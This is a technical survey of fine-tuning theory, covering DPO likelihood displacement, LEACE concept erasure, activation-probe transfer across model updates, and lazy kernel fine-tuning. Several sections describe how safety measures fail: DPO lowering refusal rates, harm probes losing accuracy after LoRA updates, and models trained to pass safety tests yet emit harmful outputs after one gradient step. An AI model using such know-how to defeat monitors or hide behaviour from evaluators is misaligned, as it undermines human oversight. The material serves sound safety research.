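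Another theorem in the paper makes no assumption about features. It shows that an implicit reward model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one, even if its probability of generating a correct response rises by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). The theorem uses only output probabilities, so it holds unchanged under full fine-tuning. In a test on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit each point of a graph once, an implicit reward model built on Pythia-1B recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but never generated one.

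### Hidden states as free parameters

The DPO loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one, even if both become less likely overall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They analyse it with the unconstrained features model, which treats the hidden state of every possible token sequence as a separate vector and trains these vectors along with the output layer.

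Let W_z be the output vector of token z. For a single prompt with one-token responses, DPO moves the prompt's hidden state in the direction W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}. This changes the score of every token z in proportion to

⟨W_z, W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}⟩.

If the two responses have similar meanings, subtracting their vectors removes much of what they share. The remaining direction may favour a token with the opposite meaning.

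For example, suppose the output vectors are (−10, 10) for "No", (−20, 10) for "Never" and (10, 0) for "Yes", and the hidden state is (0.3, 0.8). The preferred response is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", so the hidden state moves along (10, 0). The table compares a move to (0.4, 0.8) with training only the output layer until the gap between "No" and "Never" is equally large.

| | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
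|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| Only the output layer changes | 90.9% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Only the hidden state changes | 49.5% | 0.9% | 49.5% |

The last two rows have the same DPO loss. In this example, training both parts at the same learning rate would give almost the same result as the last row, because the output layer would contribute very little.

With a fixed hidden state h, the preferred token's score rises in proportion to ‖h‖², the rejected token's score falls by the same amount, and no other score changes. The preferred token must therefore become more likely, so a frozen-feature analysis of this case rules out likelihood displacement.

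When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on single Persona prompts with one-token answers, the preferred token's probability fell in every run, by between 21 and 96 percentage points. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The hidden states must have moved, so the simplifying assumption that they are frozen gets even the direction of the effect wrong here.

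Longer responses are different, because changing the output weights for one token position also affects the others. Displacement can then occur with fixed hidden states. Razin and colleagues summarise this part of their theory in the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²,

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses. If H⁺ is (3, 0), the score is 3 for H⁻ = (4, 1) and −6 for H⁻ = (1, 2). A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

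To test the CHES score, they trained models with DPO on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback comparisons, chosen at five score levels from lowest to highest. The order of the scores exactly matched the order of the changes in probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had proposed as a predictor, did not predict these changes. The success of CHES is not evidence for freely moving hidden states, because the score uses hidden states from before training and the terms behind it come from updating the output layer. The fixed-feature equations in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* contain the same kind of inner products.

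### The fall in refusals

Likelihood displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more using DPO. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them.

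On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even as the DPO loss went down. When both responses in a pair are refusals, the loss does not directly penalize making a harmful third response more likely. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rate.

Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusal rates and raised them more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. The CHES score, which comes from a simplified model, was therefore useful for choosing data, although it does not bound how far a refusal rate can fall.

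Refusals fell by similar amounts on unseen test prompts, and neither simplification fully explains this. In the unconstrained features model, an unseen prompt has its own hidden vector that training doesn't change, so only the output layer can change the response, as when all hidden states are frozen. In a transformer, prompts share the lower layers, so training on one unsafe request can also move the hidden states of another.

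## Concept erasure and activation probes after the model is updated

Concept erasure and activation probes are safety tools that work on a trained model's activations. Concept erasure edits the activations so that later computation cannot use a chosen concept, such as a person's gender. An activation probe is a linear classifier that uses the activations to detect, for example, a harmful request. A developer fits either tool to one checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, and proves or measures the tool's properties on that checkpoint. If the developer then fine-tunes the model, the tool receives activations it was not fitted to.

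### What linear erasure guarantees

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove an exact condition for erasing a concept from features so that linear classifiers cannot detect it. Every feature must have zero covariance with the concept's label, or equivalently, all classes must have the same mean feature vector. This condition holds if and only if no linear predictor of the label has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction under any convex loss.

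One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, so if the means are equal, the predictor does no better than some constant prediction. For the other direction, if the means differ, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is nonzero at the best constant prediction, so some linear classifier improves on it.

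The erasure itself has a closed form. Let μ be the mean of the features, Σ their covariance matrix and c the vector of their covariances with a two-valued concept. If Σ is invertible, LEACE replaces x with

r(x) = x − c · (cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

The general version rescales the features to have equal variance in every direction, projects out the directions that covary with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. This makes the smallest mean squared change to the features of any affine edit that meets the zero-covariance condition.

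For example, suppose z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, u is unrelated noise with variance 1, and the features are (z + u, u). Then c = (1, 0), and the formula gives (u, u). This removes only z, so the mean squared change is 1. Setting the first feature to zero would also hide the concept, but the mean squared change would be 2 because it also discards u from that feature.

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the last layer of a frozen BERT model that had processed short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while an existing classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased features, the gap rose to 0.158.

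This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees zero covariance with gender only across all the biographies together. The covariance can still be nonzero among nurses alone or surgeons alone, and a new linear head can use it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) addresses this by requiring erasure within each class of the main task.

### Four points that linear erasure leaves unchanged

Suppose the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equally likely and each is labeled with the product of its coordinates. The first two have label 1 and the other two have label −1. Both class means are (0, 0), so the covariance between the coordinates and the label is zero and LEACE changes nothing. But the nonlinear feature |x₁ + x₂| is 2 for the first class and 0 for the second, and a network can compute it with two ReLU units.

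The example also shows that the theorem concerns expected loss, not accuracy. The rule "predict 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" classifies three of the four points correctly, while a constant prediction classifies two correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that a score can also rank two classes well when their mean scores are equal. If one class always scores 0 and the other scores 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, both means are 0, but the second class ranks higher in 90% of pairs.

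A stronger condition rules out more classifiers. Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* that if all the classes agree on every moment up to order N, polynomials of degree N are no better than a constant. The four points do not meet this condition at N = 2, since the average of x₁x₂ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. But a network is not limited to polynomials of a fixed degree.

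Researchers have also tried to erase concepts so that nonlinear classifiers cannot recover them, but the guarantees are weaker. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found that protection against one kind of nonlinear classifier did not carry over to others. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) recovered part of the erased information after applying several later nonlinear erasure methods, including some that fine-tune the language model itself.

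Nonlinear erasure can also reduce accuracy on other tasks. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), nonlinear classifiers predicted gender from BERT's features for a similar set of biographies with 99.4% accuracy. Several methods lowered this to between 54% and 59%, where chance is 53.5%, but accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 80% to between 51% and 66%.

### How fine-tuning can bring the concept back

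If a developer applies LEACE and then trains only a linear head, the guarantee on expected loss still holds. Full fine-tuning can undo that guarantee, even if the eraser stays in place.

The layers above the eraser can learn a nonlinear readout of the concept. In the four-point example, they only need to compute |x₁ + x₂|, and learning to do so can lower the training loss whenever the concept helps with the training task. This can happen without any change to the features at the erased layer, so their covariance with the concept is still zero. The theorem still holds, but it no longer limits what the model can do with the concept.

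Fine-tuning the layers below the eraser can also change the feature distribution. Suppose it changes the first feature in the example from x₁ to x₁ + 0.5x₁x₂. The class means are now (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), but the old eraser still subtracts nothing, so even a linear classifier can detect the concept. Refitting the eraser on the new checkpoint restores the guarantee for linear classifiers, provided the developer still has data with concept labels.

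The second problem arises even without fine-tuning when LEACE edits several layers. Editing one layer changes the activations in every later layer, so erasers fitted separately to the original model may fail when used together. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the erasers in layer order, passing the edited activations forward before fitting the next eraser. They suggest building this procedure into training, but note that gradient descent might make it ineffective by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

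Quirke and Belrose showed experimentally that networks can learn from what linear erasure leaves behind. They applied LEACE to the images in standard datasets, with the image's class as the erased concept, and trained networks on the result. The networks still learned the classes, but more slowly. Quirke and Belrose measured difficulty by the area under the curve of test loss against the amount of training data. On one version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, erasure raised this area by 19% for a simple feedforward network, 10% for a Swin transformer and 2% for a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

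Equalising the classes' covariances as well sometimes made the task easier than it was on the original images, by about two-thirds for the ConvNeXt. The method transforms each class differently, and Quirke and Belrose explain that an expressive network can learn to recognise the transformation. They trained these networks from scratch on erased inputs, so the results don't show how quickly a pretrained language model would find a nonlinear readout.

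### Relearning what a model seemed to have lost

Most experiments on language models study unlearning, which changes the weights to remove knowledge instead of inserting an eraser. They test whether information that a model no longer shows can return after fine-tuning, but they don't test the LEACE theorem.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tried to recover facts by fine-tuning models after unlearning. It recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining for every tested method that kept good performance on other tasks. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) used a similar test, with full fine-tuning on paragraphs about each of 18 erased concepts. The paragraphs left out the answers to the test questions, so any recovered accuracy had to come from knowledge still in the model. For two earlier methods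 applied to Gemma-2-2B-it, recovery had levelled off by the end of the second pass through the paragraphs.

Fine-tuning can restore an erased concept even when the training data is unrelated to it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), networks that had learned logical clauses recovered an erased clause after fine-tuning on unrelated ones. The weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during erasure. This suggests that the erasure was a small change to the weights that ordinary training could reverse.

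A model can learn a fact for the first time during fine-tuning, so these tests need a control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data. Fine-tuning on harmless text that didn't contain the target tended to restore the target in the unlearned model. Ideally, this would not happen in the retrained model.

Without such a control, fast recovery is harder to interpret. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested six image generators, each with Van Gogh's style erased by a different method. It trained LoRA adapters on Van Gogh images for 100 steps, one image at a time. Five of the six models then produced the style in more than 80% of test images, and the sixth did so in 27.5%. Since the training images showed the style, the models may have relearned some of it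 rather than recovered it.

### Probes on base models and their successors

Unlike concept erasure, probing requires the concept to stay readable. A probe scores an input as w·g(x) + b, and if fine-tuning changes the features from g(x) to g′(x), the score changes by w·(g′(x) − g(x)). The probe's decision can change only if this shift is at least as large as the original score's distance from the threshold. Feature changes perpendicular to w don't affect the score. No theorem limits the shift for ordinary fine-tuning, so researchers have to measure how well old probes work on new checkpoints.

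In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe requests that use similar alarming words, such as requests about killing a computer process and killing a person.

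The table shows each probe's AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. The angles measure how far the direction from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe prompt had rotated.

| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on reasoning model | Rotation | AUC on instruction-tuned model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
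| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

Rotations of this size do limited damage to a probe. If the two classes are spherical Gaussians with equal variance, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them after a rotation by an angle θ, which is 87% at 30°. Tsatsos found that the probes kept between 88% and 98% on the reasoning models, more than expected from the angles, probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to w.

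The same rotation would damage an eraser much more than a probe. Suppose the classes are two standard deviations apart, so that a probe has an AUC of 0.92, and a developer erases the direction between their means. If fine-tuning rotates that direction by 30°, the old probe's AUC on unerased features falls only to 0.89. But the old eraser leaves sin 30°, or half, of the separation in place, so a new linear probe on the erased features can reach an AUC of 0.76 instead of 0.5.

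A probe's decisions can also change while its AUC stays stable, because adding the same amount to every score moves prompts across the threshold without changing the AUC. On a second dataset, OR-Bench, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and 0.053. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the reasoning models. They also beat a text-only classifier by as little as 0.03 on this dataset. Some of the successful transfer may therefore reflect alarming wording, which any successor is likely to represent, rather than a stable representation of harm.

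### Probes after narrower updates

Smaller updates have sometimes done more damage. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and reused the probes after twelve kinds of update. Some updates only quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others added rank-16 LoRA adapters trained for general instructions, safety or the removal of personal information. The updates also included QLoRA, which trains an adapter on an already quantized model. The results cover 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

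| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization only | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage depended heavily on the concept. Across all updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 of AUC in 57% of cases, but probes trained on XSTest did so in only 8%. Even a modest fall in AUC can matter when a monitor must keep false alarms rare. For the harmfulness probes, the median AUC fell by 0.024, while the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points.

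Duan and Tsatsos broadly agree that old probes keep working on XSTest, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a clear drop. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, standard XSTest probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUC (out of 100) after small LoRA and QLoRA updates that trained the model to refuse. The prompts are the same, so the difference must come partly from the model, the update, and where each study read the activations. A probe's good result on one updated model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

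In most of the failures, the updated model still encoded the information, but the old probe used the wrong direction. When Duan trained new probes on a sample of updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The old probes could also be repaired without labels, by running the old and new models on the same prompts, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 failing cases in one set of tests, where a case counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the average AUC for personal information and harmfulness returned to about its original level.

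Directions that change a model's behaviour transferred less well than Tsatsos's probes. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning when added to a model's activations. In three model families, vectors trained on the instruction-tuned model gave the base model 28% to 38% of the gain it got from vectors trained on the base model itself.

### Why passing tests before an update is not enough

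Erasers and probes depend on a model's internal activations. Even a guarantee about outputs alone can fail after one training step, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. They call a model aligned if it never gives any of a specified set of forbidden outputs, and robustly aligned for a dataset if it stays aligned after one gradient step on that data, whatever the step size.

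The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose the network ends in two linear layers, W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix A, the layers W₂A and A⁻¹W₁ have the same product, so the outputs are identical for every input, but the gradients are different. Black-box tests use only inputs and outputs, so no number of them can distinguish the two networks.

The earlier two-weight network v·b·x shows the effect. Its slope is 1 with either v = b = 1 or v = 10, b = 0.1. After one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error, with a single example at x = 1 and a target slope of 1.21, the slope rises to 1.04 from the first pair of weights and to 3.10 from the second. With at least two hidden units, Bakman and colleagues can choose A so that one step on a given dataset produces a chosen forbidden output for a chosen input. The number of forbidden outputs a network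 can hide this way grows linearly with the width of its hidden layer.

The proof assumes squared loss, a single numerical output and plain gradient descent. The update must leave some training error to correct, and its combined effect must not be perpendicular to the chosen input's features. A is chosen after the dataset and step size are known, so the theorem doesn't show that a single network fails after every possible update. It proves that a fragile network exists, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

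The proof freezes all layers below the last two, but this seems harmless here. The gradient passed down to the lower layers depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every A, so one step of full fine-tuning changes the lower layers identically in all these networks. The calculation still works if the chosen input's updated features replace its original ones, as long as the updated features also meet the proof's conditions.

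To test the idea in language models, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well at their current weights and badly after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, an instruction dataset. They then tried a step on Dolly, another instruction dataset, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The table gives results for Llama. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and the last column shows recovery of information the model was supposed to have forgotten.

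| One-step update | Original model: safe answers on AdvBench | Fragile model: safe answers on AdvBench | Fragile model: accuracy on TriviaQA | Fragile model: forgotten information (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0 |
| Alpaca | 97.3% | 8.5% | 6.2% | 1 |
| Dolly | 98.7% | 22.3% | 52.6% | 1 |
| GSM8K | 97.5% | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

The hidden behaviour appeared after updates similar to the one used in training, but mostly did not appear after a step on mathematics. Whether it appeared also depended on the step size. With steps of 0.00001, the researchers could not train a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them after it.

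These models did not come from the matrix construction, so their outputs differ from the originals', and a broad enough test might find a difference. Bakman and colleagues reply that someone could add any fixed test to the training data. They leave open whether such fragility arises without deliberate training. The original Llama changed little after one harmless step, which is mild evidence that it does not, but a real fine-tuning run takes many more steps. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certifying a model that will be updated requires examining its weights, the update rule or its behaviour after the update.

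## Extending a linear-head theorem to lazy fine-tuning

The best argument for applying linear-head theorems to full fine-tuning relies on the network's linearised model. If fine-tuning is lazy, the fine-tuned network stays close to this model. The functions that the linearised model can compute form a convex class. A theorem about convex classes, such as the misfit theorem, therefore applies to the linearised model, with tangent features in place of last-layer features, and should hold approximately for the network itself.

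Researchers often take the first premise from earlier work, as Dong and colleagues do. Moniri and Hassani write that fine-tuning "often falls into a kernel regime" and model it as regression on fixed features, but add that it can go beyond this regime in practice. Both papers cite Malladi and colleagues, who found lazy training on some tasks but not others. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), which adjusts LoRA to match full fine-tuning, also describes the linear approximation as empirically supported for pretrained language models.

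### Replacing last-layer features with tangent features

Convexity is the easiest premise to confirm, since the average of two linearised models is also a linearised model. This remains true if we allow only weight changes below a certain size, as the lazy regime requires.

Realisability also carries over in part. If a probe can represent the target, so can the linearised model, though the weight change it needs may be too large for training to stay lazy. But the linearised model can also represent the teacher's mistakes. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe a result that, for two-layer networks, the tangent model can fit any labels exactly once the weights outnumber the examples by a logarithmic factor. A student trained to convergence then has no misfit on its training inputs, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement on those inputs.

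On new inputs the misfit can still be positive, but the (C/n)^¼ term in the finite-sample bound of Charikar and colleagues becomes much larger. We can estimate it roughly by taking the complexity C to be the number of features and ignoring constants. With 100,000 weak labels, the term is about 0.45 for a head on 4,096 features and about 17 for the nine billion tangent features of the 7B model in *K2-Horizon*. A complexity measure based on the size of the weight change might give a much smaller number, but the bound would have to be proved for that measure.

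The ratio of features to labels can also change which students improve on their teachers. In one model, Moniri and Hassani train both teacher and student by ridge regression on features that vary equally in all directions. A student with fewer features than weak labels can beat any teacher that used too small a ridge penalty. With more features than labels, the student's penalty must fall within a certain range, and for some teachers no penalty works. Their error formula implies that when features vastly outnumber labels, a student can beat almost only teachers that do worse than predicting zero. In the *K2-Horizon* example, switching to tangent features raises the ratio from 0.04 to 90,000.

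Real tangent features vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes the outlook better than this. Dong and colleagues assume that the features relevant to a task lie in a few directions: d_s for the student and d_w for the teacher, with an overlap of d_o. If the teacher trains on n noisy labels and the student on N weak ones, the teacher's error from label noise is proportional to d_w/n and the student's to

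d_o/n + (d_s/N)·(d_w − d_o)/n.

With d_w = 100, d_s = 50, d_o = 20, n = 1,000 and N = 5,000, the teacher's value is 0.1 and the student's is about 0.021. If all 50 of the student's directions lay within the teacher's, the student's value would be about 0.051. To apply the formula to full fine-tuning, one would have to measure all three dimensions for tangent features, check that N is at least about d_s, and check that these features can represent the task with an error well below the label noise.

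Some theorems depend on more than convexity. Oliveira and Paquette calculate best stopping times that are specific to random features, so these would not carry over to a pretrained network's tangent features even if fine-tuning were perfectly lazy.

### A lazy model that loses the probe's guarantee

Coverage can fail even when the linear approximation is nearly exact. In the earlier two-axis example, the pretrained feature weights are (0.6, 0.8), the head starts at 0.9, and the training inputs lie only along the first axis. On the second axis, the probe correctly predicts 0.8, but the fully fine-tuned network predicts 0.744.

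The linearised model has three tangent features, one per weight, with values (0.6, 0.9, 0) for the input (1, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.9) for the input (0, 1). Gradient descent makes the smallest weight change that fits the training label, and the linearised model then predicts 0.745 on the second axis. This almost exactly matches the fine-tuned network's prediction, but both are wrong because the third tangent feature is always zero in the training data. The probe's guarantee required the training inputs to use every feature, which they no longer do.

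Reward learning has the same difficulty on a larger scale. With 100,000 comparisons, the covariance matrix has data in at most 100,000 of its nine billion directions. If a response differs from the reference in one of the other directions, the confidence bound for a linear reward doesn't limit the error in its estimated reward unless a further assumption limits the weights.

### When theory predicts lazy fine-tuning

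Malladi and colleagues study prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns classification into filling in a blank. For a film review, the prompt adds "It was" and a blank, and the model compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". The model keeps its pretrained output layer, as in most post-training.

They prove that this kind of fine-tuning becomes lazy as the network gets wider, under three conditions. The most important is that the task is "natural", meaning that on every example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output goes to zero as the pretrained network gets wider. An infinitely wide pretrained model would then solve the task from the prompt alone. Intuitively, a wide model is already nearly right, so it needs only a small change. The second condition is that the output stays bounded as width grows, but fine-tuning can still change it. The third is that the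 network fits a framework called Tensor Programs, which covers transformers.

A randomly initialised head cannot meet the first condition, so the theorem excludes the usual kind of reward model. Weak labels also make the condition hard to meet. For cross-entropy, the derivative is the difference between the predicted probability and the label. If the pretrained model assigns 99% probability to the right answer and the teacher gives the wrong one, the derivative is 0.99. The condition could hold for the weak labels only if a wide pretrained model already predicted all of them, including the mistakes, and then the student would gain nothing from training on them.

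Sun and Raskutti avoid this condition. They prove that a fine-tuned transformer differs from its linearisation by an amount of order 1/√width, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof requires pretraining to have moved the weights from their random starting values by an amount that also shrinks like 1/√width. Pretraining would then be lazy too, which is hard to reconcile with how much language models learn from it. They also assume, for convenience, that the difference between the target and the pretrained model lies in the kernel's function space, which is a form of realisability.

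### Results on 14 language tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested their theory on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Kernel regression with the NTK consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. Eight of these tasks also showed kernel behaviour during fine-tuning.

Their criteria for kernel behaviour were lenient, with thresholds they say they chose by hand. The linearised model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel had to stay below 2, so a kernel whose entries had nearly tripled would pass the second test.

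The table shows accuracy on six of the tasks after fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser on 64 examples per class. The third column gives the accuracy of the linearised model at the fine-tuned weights, and the fourth gives the accuracy of a kernel model fitted to the same data.

| Task | Before training | Linearised | Kernel regression | Fine-tuned | Share of improvement that the linearised model recovers |
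|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 93% |
| MR (sentiment) | 71.9% | 85.0% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 93% |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 32.6% | 42.9% | 49.1% | 48.5% | 65% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 65.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 60.8% | 67.9% | 35% |
| SNLI (the same question, other sentences) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 64.1% | 76.9% | 26% |

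Five tasks consistently lacked kernel behaviour: QNLI, MNLI, SNLI, TREC (classifying questions) and MPQA (judging whether short phrases are positive). Malladi and colleagues suspect that the prompts were the cause. The TREC prompt was little more than a colon, and the MNLI and SNLI prompt put "Maybe" between two sentences, which often made them ungrammatical. On the remaining task, AG News, the kernel did well but fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy, perhaps because the best learning rate was too large.

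Prompts also mattered on the tasks where the kernel did well. With a new classification head initialized from a trained probe instead of a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was 3 points. More data did not remove the gaps on the difficult tasks. With 512 examples per class and plain gradient descent, the kernel was 1 point behind on SST-2 but 9 behind on SNLI and 11 on MNLI.

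"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" proves that if full fine-tuning with gradient descent is lazy, LoRA with a high enough rank has nearly the same kernel. The result doesn't help on tasks where full fine-tuning is not lazy. The paper's kernel for Adam describes only the early part of training, and other work it cites shows that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

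### A penalty on distance from the starting weights

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues encourage laziness instead of assuming it. Their penalty adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the squared loss. Let R₀ be the distance between the model's starting predictions and the labels, over all training inputs. Let L limit how quickly those predictions change with the weights, and L′ how quickly their gradient changes. After training for a time t with very small steps,

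‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LR₀·(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

With the penalty, the right-hand side never exceeds 2LR₀/λ. Without it, the bound is 2LR₀t and grows without limit.

They then compare the network's predictions on the training inputs with those of a linearised model trained for the same time. The gap is at most

b·(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ), where b = 2L²R₀·(4L′R₀/λ + 1).

This bound grows roughly in proportion to t. For example, if L = R₀ = λ = 1 and L′ = 0.1, it is about 1.03 at t = 1 and 25 at t = 10. In this analysis, neither model's training error rises above its starting value of 1, so the gap cannot exceed 2 and the bound stops being informative at about t = 1.5.

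Part of the gap arises because the linearised model in the proof trains without the penalty, so the two models differ even if the network is exactly linear. A one-weight model f = θ that starts at 0 and has a label of 1 ends at 1 without a penalty, but at 2/3 with λ = 1. The penalty limits nonlinearity but also pulls the fine-tuned model away from the linearised model. In the earlier example, the same proof without any penalty gives 0.4t², which at t = 1 is 0.4, lower than 1.03. This assumes that the weights stay in the region where L and L′ apply. The penalty can ensure this, whereas training alone cannot.

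One could instead compare the network with the linearised model at the same weights. In the example, the penalty keeps the weights within a distance of 2, so the gap between the two is at most L′ × 2²/2 = 0.2, regardless of how long training lasts. But the misfit theorem applies to the member of the class that best fits the weak labels, and the linearised model at the fine-tuned weights may not be that member.

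Another option is to give the linearised student the same penalty, so that it minimises its average squared disagreement with the weak labels plus (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². Repeating the proof of the misfit theorem then adds at most (λ/4)‖δ‖² to the bound on the student's error, where δ is the weight change that produces the target. With λ = 0.01 and ‖δ‖ = 2, the addition is 0.01. A modest penalty therefore loosens the bound only slightly if the target is close to the pretrained model, but one would still have to bound the gap between the network and this penalised linear model.

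The two results also conflict over training time, because the misfit theorem requires the student to reach the minimum, whereas the bound on the gap favours stopping early. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found in experiments that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, even when computed on only 32 examples. Gradient descent learns very slowly along directions with near-zero eigenvalues, so it may need a long run to reach the minimum.

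### Penalties in ordinary post-training

The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning limits changes in a model's output probabilities, not in its weights. In the previous section's two-weight network, v = b = 1 and v = 10, b = 0.1 give the same outputs, so the penalty would be the same for both. But the second pair of weights is about 9 away from the first, and the kernel at x = 1 rises from 2 to about 100. Training won't necessarily move the weights this way, but the KL penalty would not prevent it.

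Ordinary weight decay doesn't have the required effect either, because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their pretrained values. Weight decay on a LoRA adapter comes closer, since shrinking the adapter moves the model back towards the pretrained one. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues stress that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with their explicit penalty.

They tested it by training rank-8 LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base for two tasks: SST-2, and CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. They used cross-entropy and AdamW instead of the squared loss and gradient descent in their theory. They also switched the penalty off for weights where it would have worked against reducing the loss.

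| λ | CoLA: distance from start | CoLA: gap to linearised model | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance from start | SST-2: gap to linearised model | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

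A stronger penalty always kept the weights closer to their starting values, but it did not always bring the model closer to its linearisation. On SST-2, every penalty strength λ tested from 0.1 to 2 left a larger gap between the model and its linearisation than no penalty. At λ = 10, the gap was 24% smaller than without a penalty on CoLA and 17% smaller on SST-2, with little loss of accuracy. Raising λ to 50 reduced the gap further, but lowered accuracy on CoLA by 5 points.

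These results support using a fairly strong penalty, but they don't test the size of the bound. The researchers estimated a smoothness constant of about 0.02, but it measures how the output changes with the input, while L and L′ concern changes in the weights.

### How much difference the guarantee can tolerate

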